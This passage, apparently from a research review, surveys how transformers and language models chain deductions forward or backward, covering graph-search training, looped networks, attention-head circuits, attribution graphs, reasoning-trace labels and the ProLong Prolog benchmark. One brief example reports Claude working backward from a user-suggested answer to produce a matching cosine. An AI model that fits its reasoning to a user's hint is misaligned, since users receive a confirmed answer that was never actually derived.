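The researchers examined the direction in two networks, using 100 graphs with lookahead nine. In the network trained on lookaheads of up to 20, the first four layers followed the backward column of the table almost exactly. In layers 1 and 2, nodes on the correct path copied mostly from one step earlier. In layer 3 they copied mostly from two steps earlier, and in layer 4 from four steps earlier. In the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12, layers 1 and 4 mostly ran backward, but layers 2 and 3 mostly ran forward.

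Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random initial weights. It may also depend on the training data, which differed between the two networks, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations. The balanced graphs may themselves favour the backward version, because their main chains lead outward from the start. The start therefore usually has several branches, while a node further along has only one parent unless one of the extra nodes supplies another.

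The first network builds sets at every node, including nodes irrelevant to the question, and could do most of this work without knowing the start or the goal. It is like a reasoner that joins the rules in the Fae problem before it looks at Fae. So even this network does not chain backward from the goal in the ordinary sense.

Other networks may not chain at all. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained transformers on pairs of nodes from one fixed graph, labelled by whether a path leads from the first to the second. The input never lists the graph's connections. If the graph is a grid whose arrows always lead to a higher coordinate, (1, 2) leads to (3, 2) but not to (3, 1), because the second coordinate would have to fall. A network that has learned the coordinates can compare them instead of following a path.

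*Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that transformers trained to find shortest paths learned a method that relies on distances between their internal representations of the graph's connections. Solving a path problem in one pass is therefore not evidence that a transformer chains forward or backward.

### The failure on larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 runs for each size. The share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. With the graphs fixed at 31 nodes, larger networks improved faster at first but showed no clear advantage in reaching the full solution. The same difficulty appeared in networks built more like ordinary language models, in which each position has access only to earlier ones, and in networks given the graphs as sentences about Alex and fictional creatures called wumpuses.

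The networks had enough layers to represent a solution, but training rarely produced one. If the reach doubles in every layer after the first, eight layers cover 128 steps, far more than these graphs require.

Writing intermediate steps helped only partly. In one experiment, the input contained the graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and the network had to choose the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but larger graphs still made training harder. Bigger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took more computation, so total computation did not fall. Adding random gaps between the visited nodes in the training examples taught a network to backtrack further, but did not help it with larger graphs.

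In the other experiment, the researchers split each step in two, as in Selection-Inference. The network first selected a visited node that still had an unvisited child, then named one of that node's unvisited children. It did well at the first task but poorly at the second on large graphs, and bigger networks again did no better.

Creswell and colleagues had found that inference was easy and selection hard, the opposite of this result, but the two studies divide the work differently. Creswell's selection step has to find statements that lead towards the goal. In this study, selection needs no planning because any node with an unvisited child will do, while inference requires finding one suitable connection in a long list and checking it against everything visited so far.

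Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, and that other methods may be needed. The possible solutions they mention are much larger networks, training that moves from easy to hard problems, and networks that reuse their layers. Later studies have mainly tested the last two, along with a more careful choice of training graphs.

Increasing network size has had mixed results. Roy and Saparov found that larger networks generalised better to unseen pairs on grids. On graphs made of many separate chains, larger networks did not improve comparably, and training on graphs with more nodes helped more. Because those networks memorised a single graph, these results provide little evidence about searching a new graph in the input.

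### Training graphs within the network's reach

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces one kind of failure to the training data. The networks it studies are given an entire undirected graph, in which every connection works both ways, and must identify which pairs of nodes are connected. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. The diameter is the number of steps between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart, counted along the shortest route. If the transformer's weights cannot be negative, it fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1.

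The reach triples with each layer because attention can match two nodes whose stored sets overlap. At first each node stores only itself and its neighbours. Two nodes that are two steps apart share a neighbour, so one can copy the other's set, which extends its reach to three steps after one layer. In the next layer, sets with a reach of three overlap at distances of up to six, and copying adds another three, for a reach of nine.

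In experiments, networks with two and three layers gave reliable answers for pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, and not beyond.

An ordinary two-layer transformer could represent the solution but did not learn it from random 20-node graphs. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but on two separate chains of ten nodes each, it almost never got every pair right, even though no two nodes in a chain are more than nine steps apart. According to the paper, this happened because some training graphs were too long for the network. It could not connect their distant nodes by merging sets, so it learned the shortcut of calling two nodes connected if both had many neighbours.

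When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with a diameter above nine from the training data, the same kind of network learned to handle the chains. Training data could also be too easy. A one-layer network can reach three steps, but when trained on graphs with a maximum diameter of two, it did not learn to connect nodes three steps apart. Training worked best when the graphs' diameters went up to the network's limit, and a few graphs beyond it did no harm.

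This weakens the case that transformers are generally unable to learn search, since changing the data was enough to replace a shortcut with a correct method. But it doesn't solve the 2024 problem, where training failed as the graphs grew even though they were within the capacity of an eight-layer network. Ye's task is also easier in some ways, because the connections have no direction and the network receives them as a table instead of a shuffled list.

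### Reusing the same layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so it can take more steps on a harder problem without more parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a single looped layer can find all the paths in a directed graph in a number of loops that grows only logarithmically. Each loop joins stored paths together, much as in path merging. The construction replaces one standard component with an idealised yes-or-no threshold.

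*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained networks to tell whether one node can be reached from another in one to five hops. An ordinary transformer was 77 percent accurate at six hops and no better than chance at eight or more. A network that reused its layers could still solve eight-hop problems.

More loops don't always help, however. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), Huitao Yang, Jianhao Huang and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied trees, trained a looped layer on chains of four nodes with three loops. They report that the layer solved chains of 16 nodes perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more.

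With too few loops, the signal between distant nodes is too weak to count as a connection. With too many, the network starts to connect everything. Training leaves a small bias that mixes each node's information with an average over all nodes. After t loops, the part of the result that depends on the graph has been multiplied by

γ^((3^t − 1)/2)

where γ is a learned number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.999, for example, 69 percent of this part would remain after six loops, about a third after seven and only 4 percent after eight. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the useful range. The analysis covers a simplified kind of attention on undirected graphs, so the exact limits need not apply to other networks.

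### Learning depth-first search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) is the most direct response to the experiments with written search steps. It studies networks that write out a depth-first search of a directed graph, including the steps back from dead ends. All its theorems have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

They first show that a two-layer network can be much smaller than a one-layer network, where size is the number of attention heads times the number of values in each vector times the number of bits per value. For a graph with N nodes and many connections, this size must grow in proportion to N² with one layer, but only N log N with two. Ignoring constant factors, that is a million versus about 10,000 for 1,000 nodes. A single layer has to bring information about all the connections to the last position at once, while in a two-layer network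 the first layer can prepare each connection for lookup, as in Brinkmann's trees.

The second layer has two heads. Suppose the search has already visited node 5 and is now at node 3, which leads to 5 and 6. The forward head adds points to both 5 and 6 but removes them from 5 because 5 already appears in the written search. The backtracking head adds a smaller number of points to the node from which the search first reached 3. Node 6 therefore scores highest. Once the search has also visited 6, the node before 3 scores highest, and the search steps back.

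This search runs forward and uses the goal only to decide when to stop. Additional layers can make it goal-directed. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a network with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead of the current node before each move to check whether a child leads to the goal. This is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 33 for eight. As in path merging, each extra layer doubles the distance over which the network combines connections. If no child passes the check, the search continues as before.

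They also prove that training can produce the two-layer method. All the training examples use one small graph with its nodes renumbered in every possible way, but the trained network can search any graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

Saparov and colleagues' earlier networks had to learn all their weights from random starting values, using varied graphs. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second in advance, chose suitable starting values for the rest, and designed the training graph for the purpose. Their proof shows that gradient training can find a general search method, but it does not establish whether ordinary training would find one on the larger graphs where it failed in 2024.

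## Deduction circuits inside pretrained language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, where deduction is one pattern among many, so they may use quite different methods from the networks in the previous section, which learned only to search graphs. Most studies of deduction inside language models use problems of one or two hops with a fixed wording, because researchers need to change one element at a time and follow its effect through billions of parameters.

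### From the goal to the rule to the fact

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B on problems like this one:

- **Rules.** A or B implies C, and D implies E.
- **Facts.** A is true, B is false, and D is true.
- **Question.** Is C true?

The prompt starts with several solved problems, so the model answers with a similar short proof, such as "A is true. A or B implies C. C is true." On problems that used only "or", Mistral wrote correct proofs about 70 percent of the time and the smaller Gemma about 83 percent. The larger Gemma scored 86 percent on a set that also included problems with "and".

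The researchers analysed how the model chooses the first word of the proof, here "A". Before writing it, the model has to determine which rule the question concerns and which fact satisfies that rule. When a model got an "or" problem wrong, it always made the mistake at this word.

Four families of attention heads do most of the work. The table gives one example of each from Gemma-2-9B.

| Family | Example | What the head does |
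|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Layer 19, head 11 | Looks from the C in the question to the C that ends "A or B implies C", with over 85 percent of its attention |
| Rule-moving | Layer 23, head 6 | Copies the information about the rule to the position where the answer starts |
| Fact-processing | Layer 26, head 12 | Puts about 60 percent of its attention on "A is true" |
| Decision | Layer 30, head 9 | Puts about 80 percent of its attention on the "A" that the model then writes |

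This is one step of backward chaining. The network matches the goal with a rule's conclusion, then looks for facts that satisfy the rule's conditions. The written proof runs in the opposite order, from the fact to the goal. Similarly, the small transformer traced paths up a tree from the goal but wrote them from the top down.

### Swapping the question, the rules and the facts

Hong and colleagues tested which attention heads affect the answer, since attention patterns alone don't show this. They ran the model on pairs of prompts and copied the output of single heads from one run into the other. When the question is about E instead of C, the first word should be "D" instead of "A". If a head contributes to that choice, copying its output from the E run into the C run pushes the model toward "D".

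They then copied only parts of each head. The part that mattered in the rule-locating heads was the one that determines where the head attends, while in the rule-moving head it was the content the head passes on. The rule-moving head attends to the same position whatever the question is, and passes on what an earlier head has stored there.

The researchers used two further swaps to test the heads' individual roles. The first exchanged the positions of the two rules, which moves the correct rule without changing the answer. When the researchers replaced the information that heads use to recognise the rules with that from the exchanged version, the largest effects came from the rule-locating heads. The second swap changed the truth values of the facts, and it had the largest effect through the fact-processing heads.

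Finally, they checked whether these heads were enough by running Gemma-2-9B on the original question while fixing the other attention heads to their outputs for the alternative question. In the table, 1 is the model's normal preference for the right first word, and a negative number means it preferred the other word.

| Heads that run normally | Preference for the right word |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
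| All 13 in the circuit | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |

Hong and colleagues call the models "lazy" because most of the relevant computation happens only after the question appears. Changing the question can't establish this by itself. Each position draws only on earlier text, and the question comes last, so the network processes the rules and facts identically whichever question follows, and the test can't detect any deductions made at those positions. The swaps of rules and facts are better evidence because they show that the network still uses both after the question appears.

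The required answer may also favour backward chaining. The proof starts with a fact, so a model that had already derived "C is true" would still have to find the fact it was derived from. Because only one rule concludes C, backward chaining never has to choose between rules. Adding a second rule for C would test whether the circuit can make that choice.

Some networks begin the deduction before reaching the question. When Hong and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on the same task, they could read part of the answer from the second layer, and the steps were much less separate. Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of heads as the smaller Gemma, but works more in parallel. Some of its fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the decision heads, and it has additional heads that respond to "and" and "or".

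### Facts first, according to another test

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, appear to find the opposite order. They tested two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where the model must give the truth value immediately. At each layer, they replaced the activity for one part of the prompt with an average. Removing the facts this way did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the question in late layers.

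This order is only weak evidence of forward chaining, although forward chaining would use the parts of the prompt in the same order. The model answers at the last word of the question, so the question is almost bound to matter in late layers. The printed one-hop example also has only one expression, so the model doesn't need the question to choose between expressions. The order of use was the same when the expression came before the facts, but the question came last in both versions of the prompt.

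Chen and colleagues also found heads in the middle and late layers that attend from the question and the expression back to the truth values, much like the fact-processing heads in *A Implies B*. The facts mattered more in late layers when the problems were harder. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a network can encode facts early and return to them after computing which ones it needs. Chen and colleagues analyzed only problems that a model solved in both the original and an altered version. These made up about 75 percent of problems for the Qwen3 models on prompts with the facts first, but only 35 to 40 percent for Llama and Mistral.

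### Attribution graphs

Both studies started with a problem and looked for the heads that solve it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that requires less guessing about what to look for. In *Circuit Tracing*, they use units called features to replace the parts of a transformer that process information within each position. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

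For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features are active and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others and the output. Researchers remove the weak connections, then group related features by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, so they test it by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used 30 million features and got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small part of the model's computation.

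The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what happens after a head attends to a rule, but not why it attends there. This gap is particularly important for deduction because, in *A Implies B*, choosing where to attend is the step that connects the goal to a rule. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

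### From Dallas to Austin

Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows an intermediate step, which recalling a memorised association would not need. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" separately activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features lead to "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributes, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

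When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the intermediate fact. They took the California features from the same question asked about Oakland, put them into the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento", so it must use the identity of the state to find the capital.

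Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, mention that multi-hop circuits in the much smaller Gemma-2 2B look similar.

The computation runs forward, from the given city to the state and then to its capital, but any method would have to find Texas before Austin. A backward chainer could start with "find the capital of some state S", set the subgoal of finding which state contains Dallas, and still produce the two names in the same order. The question also doesn't require a search, because it specifies both relations, the model recalls the facts from training, and there is no list of premises from which the model could choose a wrong one.

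### The rabbit at the end of the line

The second example starts from a goal. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and added one for "green". This changed the probability of the final word only when they intervened at the line break. When they added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

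The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the rabbit features promote features for making comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model chose a word that suited an ending in "habit" instead of "like".

Lindsey and colleagues compare this to backward chaining. It is goal-directed, since the ending helps to determine earlier words, but the model is not trying to prove a given statement. It picks the goal itself, many different lines could lead to "rabbit", and no rule specifies what must come before it. In another of their cases, which is closer to backward chaining, Claude had to multiply a cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the result was 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine, so it worked backward from a target, though only through a single multiplication.

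### Do other models plan their rhymes?

They do this much less consistently. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to write it later, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to that word. These terms do not refer to forward and backward chaining.

Five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, did better on a simpler task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually got "an" right. Suppressing the largest model's features for "accountant" made it less likely to write "an", and strengthening such features when a model had failed made "an" more likely.

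Hanna and Ameisen had models complete couplets after changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The researchers then removed the last word of the resulting line and had the model complete it again, still steering it toward the new rhyme. It succeeded no more often than it did after the original line. The change had altered the ending without leading the model to prepare for it in the rest of the line, though the larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

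Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. The others almost never did, and kept relying on the last word of the first line.

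In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads move most of the information from that last word to the line break around layer 30. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between smaller models. A feature in Gemma2 9B for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break, but its counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B is not.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activity there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin does not consider this a refutation of Anthropic's original experiment on Claude, because the models he tested are far smaller. He also notes that nobody outside Anthropic had checked that experiment from end to end, because both the model and the features are proprietary.

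### Heads behind written forward chaining

These experiments mostly concern what a model computes before writing one word or line. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) examined the internal computations of models as the models wrote longer deductions. Each problem had 8 to 18 facts and rules, and the worked examples showed forward chaining in a compact notation. At every step, the model lists what it knows, picks one or more known facts, names a rule that applies to them, and adds the conclusion.

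Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models predicted most of this text with high confidence. They were mainly uncertain about which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. A search can go wrong at any of these choices. Drawing the conclusion was comparatively easy, as it had been for the models inside Selection-Inference.

For each choice, Nguyen and colleagues altered the relevant part of the prompt and restored the original activity one attention head at a time. Heads that process facts and rules tended to be in earlier layers than heads that determine the choices. Among the heads that determine choices, the earliest match a rule's conditions with known facts, later ones implement the demonstrated search order, and the last select a fact and a rule. In Llama, restoring one head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points.

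In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the network matches known facts to the conditions of rules, as forward chaining requires. In *A Implies B*, it matches the goal to a rule's conclusion. The difference probably comes from the prompts, which both include worked examples but ask for different things. Nguyen and colleagues could also change the search order by changing the examples. After breadth-first examples, the model should next use an older fact, such as A, and after depth-first examples, a newer one, such as F. They found heads that carry information about the search order from the examples to the point where the model chooses a fact. The experiment shows how models carry out a forward search they have been shown, but not which direction they would choose on their own.

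Disabling about 3 percent of the heads, chosen for their roles in the three decisions, reduced the share of correct steps almost to zero, while disabling the same number at random did far less damage. Phi-4's score fell to 44.6 percent on PrOntoQA and 29.2 percent on ProofWriter, roughly what guessing would give. It still wrote in the format of a proof, but its reasoning was no longer valid. Disabling all of these heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by much more than random removal did, so they aren't only for logic.

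This experiment uses longer proofs than the other circuit studies, but the analysis still covers one choice at a time. At each choice, the earlier conclusions are already in the text, so the network only has to find the next step.

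## What reasoning models write, and how deep their deductions hold

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of words before they answer, including subgoals, checks and abandoned attempts. Researchers can therefore also look for forward and backward chaining in the text itself, although it shows only the order in which the model wrote the steps.

### Scoring traces for each direction

For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 192,000 traces from 18 models. A trace is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. To compare models with people, they wrote 30 new problems, gave them to 15 models, and recorded people thinking aloud while solving the same problems, which produced 1,346 usable transcripts. Ten of the problems were story problems, which present a calculation as a narrative. Ten described a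 difficulty, such as a friend who takes days to answer messages, and asked for a diagnosis and a remedy. The last ten were case analyses, with conflicting interests and no clearly defined goal.

The study looks for 28 features of reasoning, including forward and backward chaining in their usual senses. A language model marks the passages that show each feature and gives the trace a score of 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. Longer traces tend to show more features, so the researchers adjust for length:

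adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words)

The adjustment leaves the score of a median-length trace (368 words) unchanged and lowers a score of 2 to 1.71 for a 1,000-word trace. The table shows the average adjusted scores on the 30 shared problems.

| | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
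| Backward chaining | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Forward chaining is far more common in both groups. The scores rate whole traces and don't count steps, so they don't measure how much of the reasoning runs in each direction.

The first version of the paper said that models relied on "shallow forward chaining", while people organised their reasoning in nested levels and monitored it more. But models averaged higher than people on both forward chaining (1.69 against 1.11) and backward chaining (0.46 against 0.35). Much of the forward gap arises because people answered 38 percent of the problems correctly, while models, judging from the averages, got about 80 percent right. If people had been right as often as the models, with the same scores for correct and incorrect traces, their forward average would have been about 1.47. People thinking aloud also tend to leave out well-practised steps,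 which would lower their scores.

### Does either direction go with correct answers?

Forward and backward chaining both score higher in correct traces than in incorrect ones, for people and for models, but the difference is larger for forward chaining. It is 0.86 in human traces and 0.54 in model traces, compared with 0.09 and 0.26 for backward chaining.

Correct traces may contain more forward chaining partly because more of them come from story problems. The forward score is higher on story problems than on case analyses, by 0.72 for people and 0.64 for models, while the backward score is lower, by 0.24 for people and 0.14 for models. Story problems were also easier in the large collection, where models solved 72 percent of them and 56 percent of case analyses. This explanation assumes that story problems were also easier among the 30 shared problems.

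The typical order of features in successful traces also depends on the problem. It starts with forward chaining on story problems but doesn't include it on case analyses. In the large collection, forward chaining was the most common opening for procedural problems, such as solving an equation (36 percent of traces), and for diagnosis problems (45 percent). The sequences most associated with success instead began with picking out the relevant details. A reasoner that picks these out before deriving anything may be taking the goal into account, although its later steps run forward.

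Kargupta and colleagues turned the successful patterns into instructions. These raised accuracy by 5.3 points for the five most accurate models and lowered it by 3.6 points for the five least accurate. Each set of instructions combined seven features, so the experiment doesn't show what either direction of reasoning contributes.

### How reliable are the labels?

"To get the speed, I first need the time" is clearly backward reasoning, and a calculation from given numbers is clearly forward reasoning. Many passages are not clearly either. A case analysis, for example, may involve no rules, and calling it "forward chaining" then means little more than that the argument starts from the facts of the case.

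Kargupta and colleagues developed their labelling instructions on a pilot set of human transcripts. Two people scored these, and the researchers kept the lower score where the two differed. They give no figure for how well the final labels on the traces agree with human judgment. The moderate agreement they report, 0.593, is from a separate survey of 1,598 research papers. That survey found that backward chaining was a deliberate part of the design in only 9 percent of the papers.

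Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, report much better evidence that their labels are reliable, but the labels do not include either direction. They divide a trace into short steps and connect each step to the earlier ones it depends on. They use eight kinds of step, including reasoning, planning and reflection, and fourteen kinds of connection, including "infer", "verify" and "backtrack". Pairs of annotators labelled 31 traces independently. Their agreement was 0.89 for steps and 0.92 for connections, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

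The scheme can separate some forward steps from backward ones. "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore" would be a reasoning step that follows from earlier ones. "I need to show that Fae is a carnivore" would probably be a planning step, and breaking it into smaller plans would be a "decompose" connection. But "now calculate the area" can also be a planning step, and it isn't a subgoal in the backward-chaining sense. The connections don't show whether the reasoning is forward or backward either, because they all go from earlier text to later text.

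Language models then labelled 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and debate questions. On the traces that people had already labelled, the best models scored 0.865 for steps and 0.646 for connections, where 1 would mean no missing or incorrect labels. When the researchers corrected 30 of the automatic results by hand, the scores were 0.909 and 0.869. These scores may be higher partly because people correcting a plausible label often leave it in place.

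The traces of the reasoning models resemble one another. Lee and colleagues compared how often each combination of two steps and the connection between them occurs, using a measure that is zero when two models have identical patterns. The measure was 0.083 between the ordinary models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but 0.010 between the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which come from the same two developers. So the form of a trace seems to depend heavily on the training that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

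These models also correct themselves in ways that InstructGPT rarely did. On average, they checked a recent step 19.1 times per trace and a complete answer 6.1 times. Their final answers did not depend on most of the faulty steps in their traces. An unnecessary or wrong step in such a trace is therefore weaker evidence of a poor search than it was in InstructGPT's short proofs.

### Backward chaining as one of four habits

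Reasoning models may write this way partly because reinforcement learning strengthens habits a model already has. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studies four such habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and backward chaining.

The main task was Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A forward player might start with 30 − 25 because both numbers are available. A backward player might notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and set the subgoal of making 8 from the other three numbers. Both directions offer many moves, but divisibility helps the backward player. If the last operation multiplies by one of the given numbers, that number has to be 4, since 32 is not divisible by the others.

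The researchers gave the same reinforcement learning to two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low accuracy, but by the end Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30. Qwen had shown the four habits before the training, while Llama mostly had not.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on solutions that displayed them. After this priming, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen when trained with reinforcement learning. Priming with incorrect solutions that displayed the same habits worked about as well. Priming with an empty chain of thought, or with meaningless filler of similar length, did not help. The gain therefore came from the habits, not from correct answers or longer text.

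This is good evidence for the habits as a group, but much weaker evidence for backward chaining. The researchers tried priming with backtracking alone, with backtracking plus one other habit, and with all four, but never with backward chaining alone. After priming with all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while backward chaining and subgoals became less frequent. This may be because an attempt at Countdown takes one line and is easy to check, so trying many combinations can work without a subgoal. On a long proof with many irrelevant facts, the same training might favour different habits.

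The reward can also change how much a model writes. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calls, with a penalty for answers close to the length limit. For correct answers, they multiplied the penalty by the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded, so if only one attempt in eight was right, a long correct answer received an eighth of the usual penalty. The model's outputs became 30 to 50 percent shorter, and its accuracy rose on four benchmarks. If a model writes fewer subgoals after such training, it may simply have learned to leave them out.

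### Prolog programs up to depth 22

Trace labels cover many kinds of problem but can't show whether a deduction is complete. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces ProLong, a test whose answers a program can check. A model reads rules and facts in the notation of Prolog, a programming language based on backward chaining, and decides whether they prove a query.

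One of their small examples has these rules in plain English:

1. An employee may access a system if the employee is approved for it and has completed training.
2. An employee is approved for a system if the system is authorised and the employee is verified.
3. An employee is verified if a background check is complete.
4. A background check is complete if the employee's identity is confirmed.

The payroll system and the staff portal are authorised, Alice has completed training, and her identity is confirmed. The query is whether Alice may access the staff portal.

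A backward reasoner uses each rule once. It looks first for approval and training, then for authorisation and verification, then for the background check, and finally for the confirmed identity. A forward reasoner derives six new facts: the background check, the verification, and then approval and access for each of the two systems. The two facts about payroll play no part in the proof.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues print a trace in which a Qwen3 model solves the symbolic version of this problem. The model writes "Start with the query", works down to the confirmed identity, and then states the results in reverse order, back up to the query. The written steps are backward chaining, much as a Prolog program would do it. The notation may have encouraged this, since the prompt describes the task as deciding whether a program can prove a query.

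The full test has 2,400 problems at even depths from 0 to 22. Every statement that needs a rule has exactly one, and the rules contain no loops. For each depth, the researchers generated 100 programs and asked two questions about each, one provable and one not. They created the unprovable question by copying the facts for different objects and changing one of the copied facts.

The programs grow much faster than their depth. The table gives the medians.

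| Depth | Rules | Facts | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

The proofs can branch, although the paper calls them linear chains. A rule usually has several conditions, and each may need another rule to prove it. At depth 22, the longest chain has 22 steps, but the whole proof uses more than 2,400 rules.

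All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow programs, but beyond depth 10 most scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67 percent at depth 20, the same score a model would get by solving a third of the problems and guessing on the rest.

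### Small errors in very long proofs

As the programs grew, most models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labeled 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable and got 91 of the unprovable ones right. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up when the proof becomes too long to follow.

Small, independent errors could produce much the same pattern. To confirm that a query is provable, a reasoner must find every required fact. If it overlooks each fact with probability e, the chance of finding all n of them is

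(1 − e)^n

About half the facts in each program concern the other query, so proving a query takes about 134 facts at depth 10 and 3,190 at depth 22. A reasoner that overlooked one fact in a thousand would confirm 87 percent of the provable queries at depth 10 but only 4 percent at depth 22. Overlooking a fact doesn't lower the score on unprovable queries, because the answer is still "unprovable".

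GPT-5.5's explanations for its wrong answers fit this account. When it rejected a provable query, it typically started the proof correctly and later stated that a required fact or rule was missing, although the program contained it. A reasoner could make this mistake working backward and abandon a subgoal it could have proved, or make it working forward and never apply the rule that needed the overlooked fact.

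The paper concludes that these models have not learned a robust and general form of backward chaining. The scores support a broader claim, that the models don't reliably complete very long deductions in the tested conditions. They don't show a weakness specific to backward chaining, because forward and backward chaining both have to use every rule and neither has to choose between competing rules. If anything, the test slightly favours backward chaining, since a full forward search also derives facts for the other query.

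A test of whether a model reasons forward or backward would need two versions of the same proofs. One version could add rules that apply to the known facts but don't help prove the query, which would burden a forward reasoner. The other could add an equal number of rules that conclude the needed statements but have conditions that can't be proved, which would burden a backward reasoner. A larger drop in accuracy on one version would be evidence about which direction the model uses.

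### Did the models run out of room?

The researchers capped the output at 64,000 tokens for most models and 82,000 for the Qwen models. Two of the eight models, both Qwen3.5, often reached the cap without giving an answer, even at depth 10, where the program is only about 2,500 tokens long. Some of their errors therefore come from running out of tokens rather than from reaching a wrong conclusion.

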